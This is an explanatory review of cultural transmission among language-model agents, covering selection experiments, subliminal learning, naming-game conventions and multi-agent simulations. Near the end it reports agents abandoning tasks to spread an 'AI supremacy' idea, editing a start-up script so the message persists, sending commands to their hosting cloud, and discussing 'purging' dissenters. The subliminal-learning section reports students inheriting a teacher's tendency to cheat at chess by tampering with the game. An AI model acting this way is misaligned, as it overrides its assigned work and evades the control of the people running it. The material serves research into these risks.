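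With conformist bias, agents adopt the majority's view more often than they would by copying at random. In a simple model from Boyd and Richerson, each newcomer looks at three agents. If all three agree, it does as they do. It adopts the value with probability (1 − D)/3 if one of them holds it and (2 + D)/3 if two do, where D is the strength of conformity. When D is 0, this is the copying rule of the voter model. If a share p of the population holds the value, the expected change in one generation is

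Δp = D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D = 0.5, a share of 0.40 falls to 0.376 and a share of 0.60 rises to 0.624. Conformity therefore favors common values over rare ones. It multiplies a very rare value's share by 1 − D in each generation, so if D is above one third, the value can't become established even if its holders leave 1.5 times as many copies as other agents.

Prestige bias, the tendency to copy successful or respected agents, can spread values that had nothing to do with the success, because a newcomer often can't tell which of a successful agent's habits mattered. Content bias is a tendency to favour ideas because of their content. Vallinder and Hughes cite an experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which language models passed stories along a chain and, like people, favoured social and negative information. Content bias can affect both which ideas survive and how agents reword them,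 so it can enter both terms of the Price equation.

### Selection among language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether populations of language-model agents would evolve cooperation. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents played each other more than once, so an agent could benefit from generosity only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

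Average resources grew across generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in three of its five runs. In those three, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may require a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish this. Resources fell slightly in all five GPT-4o runs, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved before collapsing. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, Claude's populations did better, but Gemini's did much worse because its agents punished in 14% of encounters.

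It is unclear how much of this was selection. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents they outlasted, while this happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were less so. That difference belongs to the second term of the Price equation. If a model tends to make any strategy more generous when rewriting it, generosity will grow even if survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't rule this out. The agents also knew that only the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it.

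All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the rankings are weak evidence about current agents. No one appears to have published a direct replication with newer models. The closest later experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), added the control that the donor game lacked.

In one experiment, populations of 20 agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a prompt for its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.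 In the control condition, two random agents left each round and random survivors supplied the new prompts. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts knew the payment rules, and the agents received no feedback.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
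| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random survival | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The sharp fall in accuracy happened in a market that did not reward accuracy. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so removing the agents that used many tokens also removed the accurate ones. Across all agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Prompts in the token market ended up with lines such as "You are a silent calculator". A value could likewise spread or vanish because it correlates with a trait that affects survival.

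In the control condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without selection, which shows why the donor game's result is hard to interpret. With only ten runs, the rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that the rewriting itself favoured longer and more careful prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the rise in tokens when errors cost money.

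Drift also eliminated most founding lineages when survival was random. Although no agent had an advantage, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants after 25 rounds. In the token market, the average was 1.3, and in eight of ten runs the whole final population descended from one founder. Selection there was harsh because an average agent used 309 tokens per answer, lost 209 units a round, and could last only about five rounds.

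This is good evidence that selection on prompts can work quickly with a recent model. But the experiment used only one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted. Accuracy and brevity are work habits more than values, though some surviving prompts included priorities, such as putting accuracy before speed.

### When a judge picks the training data

Selection can also act on a single model's answers before they become training data. In a five-week course project in 2026, a researcher gave small language models a value by fine-tuning them either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, then followed that value through repeated rounds of such selection. The models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, have about 4 and 7 billion weights.

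In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The model then trained on those answers, and the researcher measured its value again on prompts it hadn't trained on. For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, the model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the value was how insecure the original, untrained model rated those answers, from 0 to 1.

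A simple rule worked well, which was that the model's next value would equal the average value of the answers the judge had kept. Before the judge chose, the researcher could estimate that average from two measurements. Spread is the standard deviation of the value scores among the six answers. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The forecast is

next value = average of the six answers + spread × agreement

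For example, if the answers average 0.50, the spread is 0.30 and the agreement is 0.40, the forecast is 0.62. If all six answers are alike, the spread is zero and no judge can move the value. The formula closely resembles the first term of the Price equation, with the judge's choices in place of the number of copies. The formula probably needs no extra factor because the best two of six answers average about one standard deviation above the mean on the judge's own scale. A judge that kept only the best answer would select more strongly.

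Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. The researcher then predicted whole runs using only first-round measurements and compared the errors with those from a forecast of no change in the value.

| What the researcher forecast | Average error | Average error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
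| The next value, from the answers kept | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| One round ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Four rounds ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| The final value, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The baseline, which assumes no change, does fairly well in the top row, probably because that row covers all rounds and the value changed mostly in the early ones. The advantage over the baseline is much larger for whole runs.

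The researcher also added random noise to the forecast, scaled to the errors already observed. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 and 1.20 times per run) and had similarly scattered endpoints. The ranges meant to contain 80% of final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide. This is a weaker test than predicting new experiments, because the size of the noise was estimated from the same experiments.

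Two interventions worked as the formula suggests. In one run, the value had stopped moving because the answers had become too similar. Adding answers from the original model restored the variation and let the judge move the value again. In another run, the preference for risk had climbed close to its maximum, and a judge that always preferred the safest answer reversed it. The researcher tried each intervention only once.

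Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run. Training changes the answers the judge sees, and the judge's preferences among the new answers may relate differently to the value. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this raised some values and lowered others. A forecast based on the first round can't anticipate such changes. The evidence covers only two small models, short runs and two values. The score for insecure code is based on how a model describes its coding, not on the code it writes. A developer using a larger model or another training method would need to check the rule again.

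### Subliminal learning

The forecast above works only if the value can be measured in the answers. But training data can pass on a trait even when readers can find no trace of that trait in the data, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You love owls" and continues short sequences of numbers. Researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the owl prompt. After fine-tuning, it often names the owl as its favourite animal and brings owls into answers to everyday questions.

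Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model. According to the summary of their explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher moves toward the teacher when it learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject. Intuitively, the change that makes a model favour owls also slightly shifts which numbers it picks, so a student that learns the numbers also acquires some of the preference. In a model with different weights, owls and those numbers may not be connected in this way.

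Later work partly supports this condition. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, and found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. A Qwen student trained by an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training.

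Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They used small models and many training settings, and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. All these rates were well above chance, so transfer from number sequences doesn't require a shared base model.

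How much it helps for the teacher and student to come from the same model depends on the training method. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. In the experiments with next-word probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues also trained saved versions of a single model on each other's numbers. They explained most of the variation in transfer by multiplying a teacher factor by a student factor and correcting for how close together the versions were in training. An agent-based model could use the same form, giving each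 AI model one number for how strongly it passes on traits and another for how readily it acquires them.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Much of the evidence comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak arose from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest rank gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student trained at the lowest rank named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared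 with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

This fits the explanation that *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) draws from other recent work, that many training examples each push the student weakly in the same direction. It also means that inspecting a dataset can't show how much of a trait it will pass on, because that depends on how a developer uses the dataset.

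Another result from Nief and colleagues raises doubts about whether the student acquires a value at all. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that said the student was ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, but in only 1% when given Qwen's usual prompt. A preference that depends on one system prompt is not a lasting disposition across many situations, and a test that uses a different prompt could miss it completely.

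According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees were simplistic traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits, using teachers and students from the same base model. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. Another teacher always tried to cheat at a chess task that it could win only by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this tendency.

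In all of these experiments, the student showed less of the trait than its teacher. The chess students acquired about 53% of the difference between the original model and the teacher. If each generation of students acquired the same fraction from its teachers, the third would have about 15% of the original difference. This is only an illustration, since Dubiński and colleagues gave the first teacher its tendency by directly altering its internal activity, and a student that became a teacher might pass on more or less. But it suggests that a trait inherited in this way would fade over generations unless selection favoured the models that held it.

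## Measuring a language model's transmission rule and simulating from it

The transmission rules described so far came from theory or from studies of people. A researcher can measure a language model's rule directly by presenting the model with the same social situation thousands of times, with no memory of earlier trials. A simulation can then use the measured rule instead of an invented one.

### From response probabilities to a simulation

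The method has five steps:

1. List the social situations an agent can face, such as every possible history of its recent encounters.
2. Describe each situation to the model in a prompt and record the probability of each response.
3. Store the probabilities as a table, or as a curve if the situations differ in only one number.
4. Simulate a population in which each agent looks up its current situation and draws a response at random, using the stored probabilities.
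5. Run a smaller population of live models and check that the results match.

For the second step, researchers can use the scores, called logits, that a language model calculates for every possible next token. They keep only the scores of the permitted answers and convert them into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ/T)

Here wᵢ is the score of answer i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. If there are two permitted answers and their scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. The same model therefore follows a different transmission rule at each temperature.

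Without access to the scores, a researcher can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but this is slow. With ten repetitions, the standard error of an estimated probability can be as high as 0.16, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 repetitions.

### Conventions and collective bias in the naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group settles on a shared word. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, and each then sees the other's word. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group, but repeated pairings usually produce it.

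In the classic mathematical version, each agent keeps a list of words it has heard. A speaker picks a word from its list at random. If the hearer has that word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If not, the hearer adds it. This rule treats all words alike, so each is equally likely to become the shared word.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with live models, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters and the scoring, which was 100 points for a match and minus 50 for a mismatch. Agents weren't told that they belonged to a larger group. Populations of all four models settled on a single letter. All except Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds, where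 a round contains as many encounters as there are agents. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every agent at every encounter, so its order can't explain this. Individual preferences explain part of it. For example, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which single agents strongly preferred from the start. But with a list of ten letters without A, single Claude and Llama 2 agents had no significant preference, and their populations still favoured certain letters. This is a collective bias, a group's tendency towards one outcome that its members' separate preferences don't explain.

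To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues measured Llama 3.1's responses in a game with only two letters, Q and M. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent remembers | Probability that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 |
| Picked Q, partner picked M | 0.951 |
| Picked M, partner picked Q | 0.005 |
| Both picked Q | 0.003 |
| Both picked M | 0.990 |
| Picked M against Q, then Q against M | 0.848 |
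| Picked Q against M, then M against Q | 0.549 |

Agents nearly always keep a letter that has just matched and switch after one mismatch. Averaged over the four possible first encounters, the probability of picking M is 0.487, not significantly different from one half. After two encounters, agents clearly favor M. An agent that has failed twice and last picked Q switches to M with probability 0.848, while one that has failed twice and last picked M switches to Q with probability 0.451. Averaged over the eight most common histories, the probability of picking M is 0.563. More agents then succeed with M and keep using it, so M usually becomes the convention.

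Fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause the bias. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurements on a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training. The model initially had no preference between the two random strings they used, but it showed a strong bias by the second encounter.

### Committed minorities

Once a population has agreed on a word, it keeps using that word unless disturbed. Ashery and colleagues tested how easily a committed minority, agents that always use a rival word, could overturn the agreement. Minorities below a critical size caused only some mismatches, but larger ones made the whole population switch.

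The critical size varied from 2% of the population with Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2, or 16 agents in 24. Overturning the letter that tended to win from a fresh start took a larger minority than overturning the other. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which the threshold for groups of people was 25%.

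These figures depend partly on how long the researchers waited. For three of the four models, they counted only changes that happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded eventually. The minority also had an easier task than it would have with many real values, because agents earned the same points for matching on any word, and switching lost them only the points from a few mismatches.

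### Simulating larger groups from a stored table

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) applied the full method to the naming game, using GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model). Agents chose between two words and remembered their last five encounters.

With two words, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters, few enough to measure every one. With ten words, there would be more than ten billion, so a complete table is practical only when agents have few choices and short memories. In a single round with 10,000 agents, a table replaces 20,000 calls to the model, one for each word choice.

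Simulations from the table closely matched runs with live models. The match is unsurprising, because agents in this game differ only in their memories and the table covers every memory. The comparison mainly tests whether the researchers extracted the probabilities correctly. It can't show that the same rule would hold for agents that read files or write long messages to one another. The prompt asked for the word before any explanation, so the table describes immediate responses. An agent that reasons before it answers might follow a different rule.

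Flint and colleagues tested eleven pairs of words with known social associations, such as "her" and "his", and ran each simulation 1,000 times with 24 agents. Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It could amplify a preference. Agents that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their initial preference would suggest.
- It could create one. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" usually agreed on "African".
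- It could reverse one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

Flint and colleagues measured an agent's individual preference when its memory was empty, which is only one of the 1,365 situations. The group's choice depends on how agents respond in the others, so it can reverse that preference. The classic naming game can amplify a preference but can't create or reverse one, because its agents have the same preference whatever their history.

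Single agents of QwQ, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same initial preference, but populations of QwQ and Phi agreed on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his". Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this difference.

### Why larger groups become predictable

The outcome became more predictable as the group grew. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations that reached agreement chose "African" over "White".

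| Number of agents | Share of runs agreeing on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In small groups, a word that gets ahead by luck in the first few encounters quickly fills most agents' memories, and the group settles on it. In large groups, early luck averages out, so the model's slight bias toward one word determines the result. Drift can similarly overwhelm weak selection in small populations.

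Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". A test with a few dozen agents can therefore suggest that a group might settle on either option, even when a deployment of thousands would always settle on the same one. Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents briefly justified their choices. Groups of neutral agents still developed a bias, which grew with group size, but they have yet to test reversal thoroughly with this version.

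To explain this pattern, they wrote an equation for a population so large that chance no longer matters. This is called a mean-field equation, and it assumes perfect mixing. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave memory k when they meet another agent. The second counts agents that enter it. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. These probabilities come from the stored table.

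A simpler case shows how the equation works. Suppose agents remember only their last encounter, and let m be the share of choices that are M. An agent's last encounter was then M against M with probability m², Q against Q with probability (1 − m)², and each kind of mismatch with probability m(1 − m). With the Llama 3.1 probabilities measured by Ashery and colleagues, the share in the next round is

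m′ = 0.990m² + (0.951 + 0.005)m(1 − m) + 0.003(1 − m)²

The share falls from 0.5 to 0.487 and eventually settles at about 0.06, where m′ equals m. So a rule that looks neutral on average can lead almost all of a large population to one letter. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If agents switched equally often in both directions after a mismatch, with probability 0.973, the share would settle at about 0.35. This example is not a forecast for the real game, where longer memories favour M.

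For the full game, Flint and colleagues checked whether each possible agreement was stable, meaning that the population would return to it after a small disturbance. In most cases, either only the favoured word was stable or both words were. If both are stable, a population that starts with empty memories reaches the favoured word, but one that already agrees on the other word can stay there. Neither word was stable for large Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more", which explains why they never settled.

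*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) added committed agents to the equation, calculated the critical minority for every pair among eight words for emotions, and confirmed that the results matched simulations. In populations of one DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. For a different pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. One word was replaced by another without any committed agents, and no minority could bring it back. A simulation that assumes a single tipping point for a population, such as 25%, would miss these differences.

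### An adoption curve for a claim about the weather

In the naming game, agents choose a word and benefit from making the same choice as others. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured whether a model accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, which is closer to persuasion. They chose this claim because it had no moral content, the model couldn't look up the answer, and they could make the claim less plausible by changing the temperature.

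Banerjee and Moghaddas told the model that k of the agent's ten peers had accepted the claim and that the others had not given an opinion, then asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They compared the scores of the two answers for every k from 0 to 10, which gave an adoption curve with eleven points. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, and they repeated the study with Mistral-7B and with claims about commuting times.

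The curves were S-shaped. Adoption was unlikely with few endorsements, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off, as in complex contagion. For Mistral, the number of endorsements needed to make adoption more likely than not was 2.1 for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. (The fractions come from interpolating between whole numbers.)

Acceptance also depended on the source and the agent's persona. Qwen needed three endorsements for a plausible claim if its peers were professional meteorologists, but 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. Agents with a persona described as credulous accepted even implausible claims after one endorsement, while those with personas described as skeptical or independent never accepted any.

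The standard persona probably accounts for some of the S shape. Its instructions included "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which nearly describes a threshold rule. The results for the other personas also show that such instructions strongly affect the curve. The study is therefore better evidence that a system prompt can set an agent's transmission rule than that language models have an S-shaped rule by nature.

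Banerjee and Moghaddas also found that plausibility, source and persona mostly moved the same curve left or right. Adding a separate effect for each factor explained 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. A modeller could therefore store one curve and three adjustments instead of a separate curve for every combination, though this would be less accurate for Mistral.

### Spread and persistence in groups of 30

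Banerjee and Moghaddas next placed 30 agents on a network in which each had about six contacts. Around 12% accepted the claim at the start. At each step, the program converted the share of an agent's contacts that believed the claim into a number out of ten, so an agent with three believers among six contacts saw that five out of ten peers had accepted the claim. They ran the simulation 100 times per network, for 15 steps each time. The table gives the average share of believers at the end.

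| Model and claim | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, commuting time | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The advantage of clustering fits Wan and colleagues' findings, since these agents usually adopted a claim with reinforcement but rarely without it. However, Banerjee and Moghaddas chose claims of intermediate plausibility, whose outcome was most uncertain. The network probably matters much less for claims that nearly all agents accept or nearly all reject.

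The program called the model during each run, but with the same kind of prompt that had produced the adoption curve. The runs therefore show what the curve implies for a group, but they do not test the curve independently. An independent test would require agents to exchange messages in their own words.

In another experiment, Banerjee and Moghaddas tested whether agreement would last. They measured a second curve, the probability that an agent keeps a belief given how many of its peers still hold it. They then raised the share of agents that permanently believed a claim in stages from zero to 40%, and lowered it back to zero. Once the whole group believed the claim, it continued to do so even after that share returned to zero. The difference between the upward and downward paths was greatest for the least plausible claims, which were as hard to remove as they were to establish.

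This persistence follows from the second curve. In a group that fully agrees, every agent reads in its prompt that all ten peers still accept the claim, so hardly any agent gives it up. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a false consensus is harder to remove than to establish, but they only withdrew support for the claim, without adding agents that argued against it or evidence that it was false. Opposition could make a large difference, since a few committed agents in the naming game sometimes overturned a complete agreement.

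### Working backwards from recorded runs

A rule measured in advance might leave out something that matters once agents interact. Another approach is to run live models first and then look for a simple rule that reproduces their behaviour. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CoevolveSim. Groups of 48 agents judged whether statements about medical treatments were correct, incorrect or neither. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw a summary of its neighbours' judgements and made a new judgement, which the researchers read from the model's token probabilities.

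The 2,560 runs covered 20 statements, 32 networks and four kinds of group. Some groups used one general-purpose Llama model throughout, while others also included 14 versions fine-tuned for fields such as medicine or chemistry. Giving identical models different job titles made them change their judgements more often but had no significant effect on overall agreement. Adding the specialist models raised the share of agents that held the most common view by 17 to 19 percentage points over a run.

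Savcisens and colleagues then fitted four surrogate models, which are simple statistical rules that predict an agent's next judgement. Their purpose was to find out whether familiar opinion rules could account for the results, and what information those rules needed:

- M1 used only the agent's current judgement.
- M2 added the distribution of judgements across the whole population.
- M3 instead added the distribution among the agent's neighbours.
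- M4 added the agent's job title and underlying model to M3.

M2 was best at reproducing the level of agreement in every kind of group. In groups with specialists, it scored about 92%, compared with about 75% for M1. M4 was best at predicting individual agents' final judgements in those groups. Forecasting overall agreement may therefore require less detail than forecasting which agents will change their minds.

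M2's success also shows that a good fit doesn't identify the mechanism. M2 relies on the population-wide distribution, which the agents never saw. M3 used what they did see, their neighbours' judgements, but reproduced agreement slightly less well. In groups this small, the population average may predict where opinion is heading more reliably than neighbours' judgements do. M2 could fail on a network with isolated clusters, where neighbours differ more from the population as a whole.

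### Groups that mix different models

Except for some of the CoevolveSim groups, each of these populations consisted of copies of one model. A mixed population needs a rule for each pairing of listener and speaker, unless one of the two affects transmission much more than the other. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested this with seven models on three tasks: judging sentiment, answering common-sense questions and detecting sarcasm. When two models disagreed, the listener saw the speaker's answer and explanation and then reconsidered. The researchers repeated each step ten times and calculated how far the listener's probabilities moved towards the speaker's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

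Most scores were above 0.5, and average scores varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10). The larger Gemma model scored between 0.78 and 0.89 as a listener, depending on the task, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.28 on sarcasm. How consistently a model answered when asked repeatedly poorly predicted its resistance to other models. On sarcasm, Gemma gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the texts, but it readily changed its answer after hearing from another model.

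Sometimes a listener became more committed to its original answer after seeing the opposing one. This happened in about 15% of interactions on sarcasm, 12% on common-sense questions and 7% on sentiment. Averaging, copying and ordinary threshold rules can't represent this, because they never make an agent move away from another agent's view.

One number per listener might be a reasonable first approximation for a mixed population, but a modeller couldn't safely estimate it by testing each listener with copies of itself. When gpt-oss-20b listened to other models rather than a copy of itself, its influence scores were 17% to 79% lower, depending on the task. For the larger Llama model, they were 13% to 27% higher. So a simulation based on how copies influence one another would overestimate how easily other models sway gpt-oss-20b and underestimate how easily they sway the larger Llama model.

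## Simulations in which language models are the agents

A stored table works when agents choose between a few answers, but not when they write free text to one another. In that case, researchers call the language model each time an agent acts, so the model serves as the transmission rule. This is slow and expensive, and the results are harder to explain, but it can produce behaviour that the modeller didn't anticipate.

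### One round of a simulation

Most such simulations repeat four steps for each agent:

1. The program puts together the agent's context from its standing instructions, its memory and any new messages.
2. The model writes a reply and may use tools, for example to message another agent or edit a file.
3. The program delivers the messages and saves the files, which agents can read in later rounds.
4. A separate test scores the agent's beliefs or values.

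Suppose a message urges a coding agent to tell the user about every doubt it has. The agent may agree and then forget, or it may agree and add a line to its notes. Its reply could look the same in both cases, but the test in the fourth step should tell them apart. It is safest to run the test on a copy of the agent's context and files, because a question asked during the run can affect what the agent does next.

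*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) illustrates why the messages alone aren't enough. It covers 4,400 runs on networks of 18 to 42 agents, in which one persuader, or two with opposing aims, tried to change the others' stance on a policy. In each of ten rounds, agents read a limited feed of posts and could then comment, repost, like or do nothing. The researchers then asked each agent a seven-point question about the policy, read the model's probability for every answer, and averaged the answers, weighted by these probabilities, into a score from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that splits its probability equally between the fifth and sixth answers scores 0.75.

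With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, depending on the model. But the agents rarely expressed a change of mind explicitly. In their messages, 12.4% softened an earlier view, and fewer than 0.3% announced a reversal or a firmer stance. Percentages of agents and of messages aren't directly comparable, since one agent writes many messages, but someone who read only the messages would probably have missed much of the movement.

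### What free text adds and what it costs

Numerical rules require the modeller to decide in advance which opinions are close together. Lorenz and Gunes, in *Filter bubbles in an agent-based model where agents update their worldviews*, start from a model that places every person and news item on a two-dimensional map of attitudes. A person remembers an item only if it lies within a set distance of their own position, much as in the bounded-confidence rules. They propose replacing each person's position with a list of statements and asking a language model whether someone with that worldview would agree with a new statement. The modeller then doesn't have to measure the distance between "it is important to follow traditions" and "European unification should go further".

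Free text also lets an idea change as agents retell it, and lets agents respond in ways that no preset rule covers. For example, an agent can ask for reasons, accept part of a proposal, or warn its colleagues about the sender.

The main constraint on these simulations is computation. Lorenz and Gunes calculate that 100 agents with an average of 20 friends each would need 2,100 model calls per time step, 100 for the day's news and 2,000 for friends' posts. Repeating a 100-step simulation 100 times would take 21 million calls. Researchers therefore tend to use small groups and few repetitions, which leaves wide uncertainty about anything that varies between runs.

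The results can also depend on how the researcher words and arranges the prompt, so Lorenz and Gunes recommend testing single decisions before running a whole population. They have not yet reported a simulation that uses this proposal. Surprising results are harder to explain than in a threshold model, where the modeller can trace an adoption to the contacts that triggered it. With a language model, the modeller usually has to change one part of the set-up and run everything again to find the cause.

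### An idea in a team of six

Simulations in which agents write free text can reveal much more than the number of adopters, as Papadopoulos and colleagues' study of coding teams shows. In each team, one agent started with an idea and could only send messages. The other five had programming tasks and shared files, and could message one another. Each agent had 30 turns. The ideas were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country (China, America or Germany, in separate trials), and the supremacy of AI over humans.

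In one team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the first agent's messages about whales led others to plan a map of underwater microphones. An agent that had started without the idea sent a colleague a technical description of sperm whale clicks. The team wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, though it had no access to email. At the end, the agents' memory files contained project specifications and reflections on whales.

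A team of agents running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted a belief in AI supremacy. The agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos into shared files and edited a start-up script so that the message would reappear. In one of 20 trials, agents also sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them. None of this caused real harm, and the more serious actions were rare.

Agents in the trials of harmful ideas also often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not adopted the idea, even when neither side of the conversation had started with it. The transmission rules described earlier would not produce this behaviour, because they let an adopter influence a non-adopter but not choose to stop interacting with it. If agents isolate dissenters, the spread of the idea also changes which agents are in contact.

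Adoption depended on both the idea and the model. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. The benign ideas spread more widely.

Adoption also depended on which agents could message each other. In one arrangement, the first agent could message all five others. In another, it could message only one, which could message the rest, and adoption was much lower because the idea usually stopped at that intermediate agent. However, the researchers had developed the ideas in the first arrangement, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the extra step.

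*Belief Cascades* also found that relayed influence was weak. In runs with two persuaders, reading their posts directly was associated with a total shift of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 over ten rounds. Relayed versions of the second persuader's posts were associated with a shift of only 0.015 to 0.053. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign posts to agents at random.

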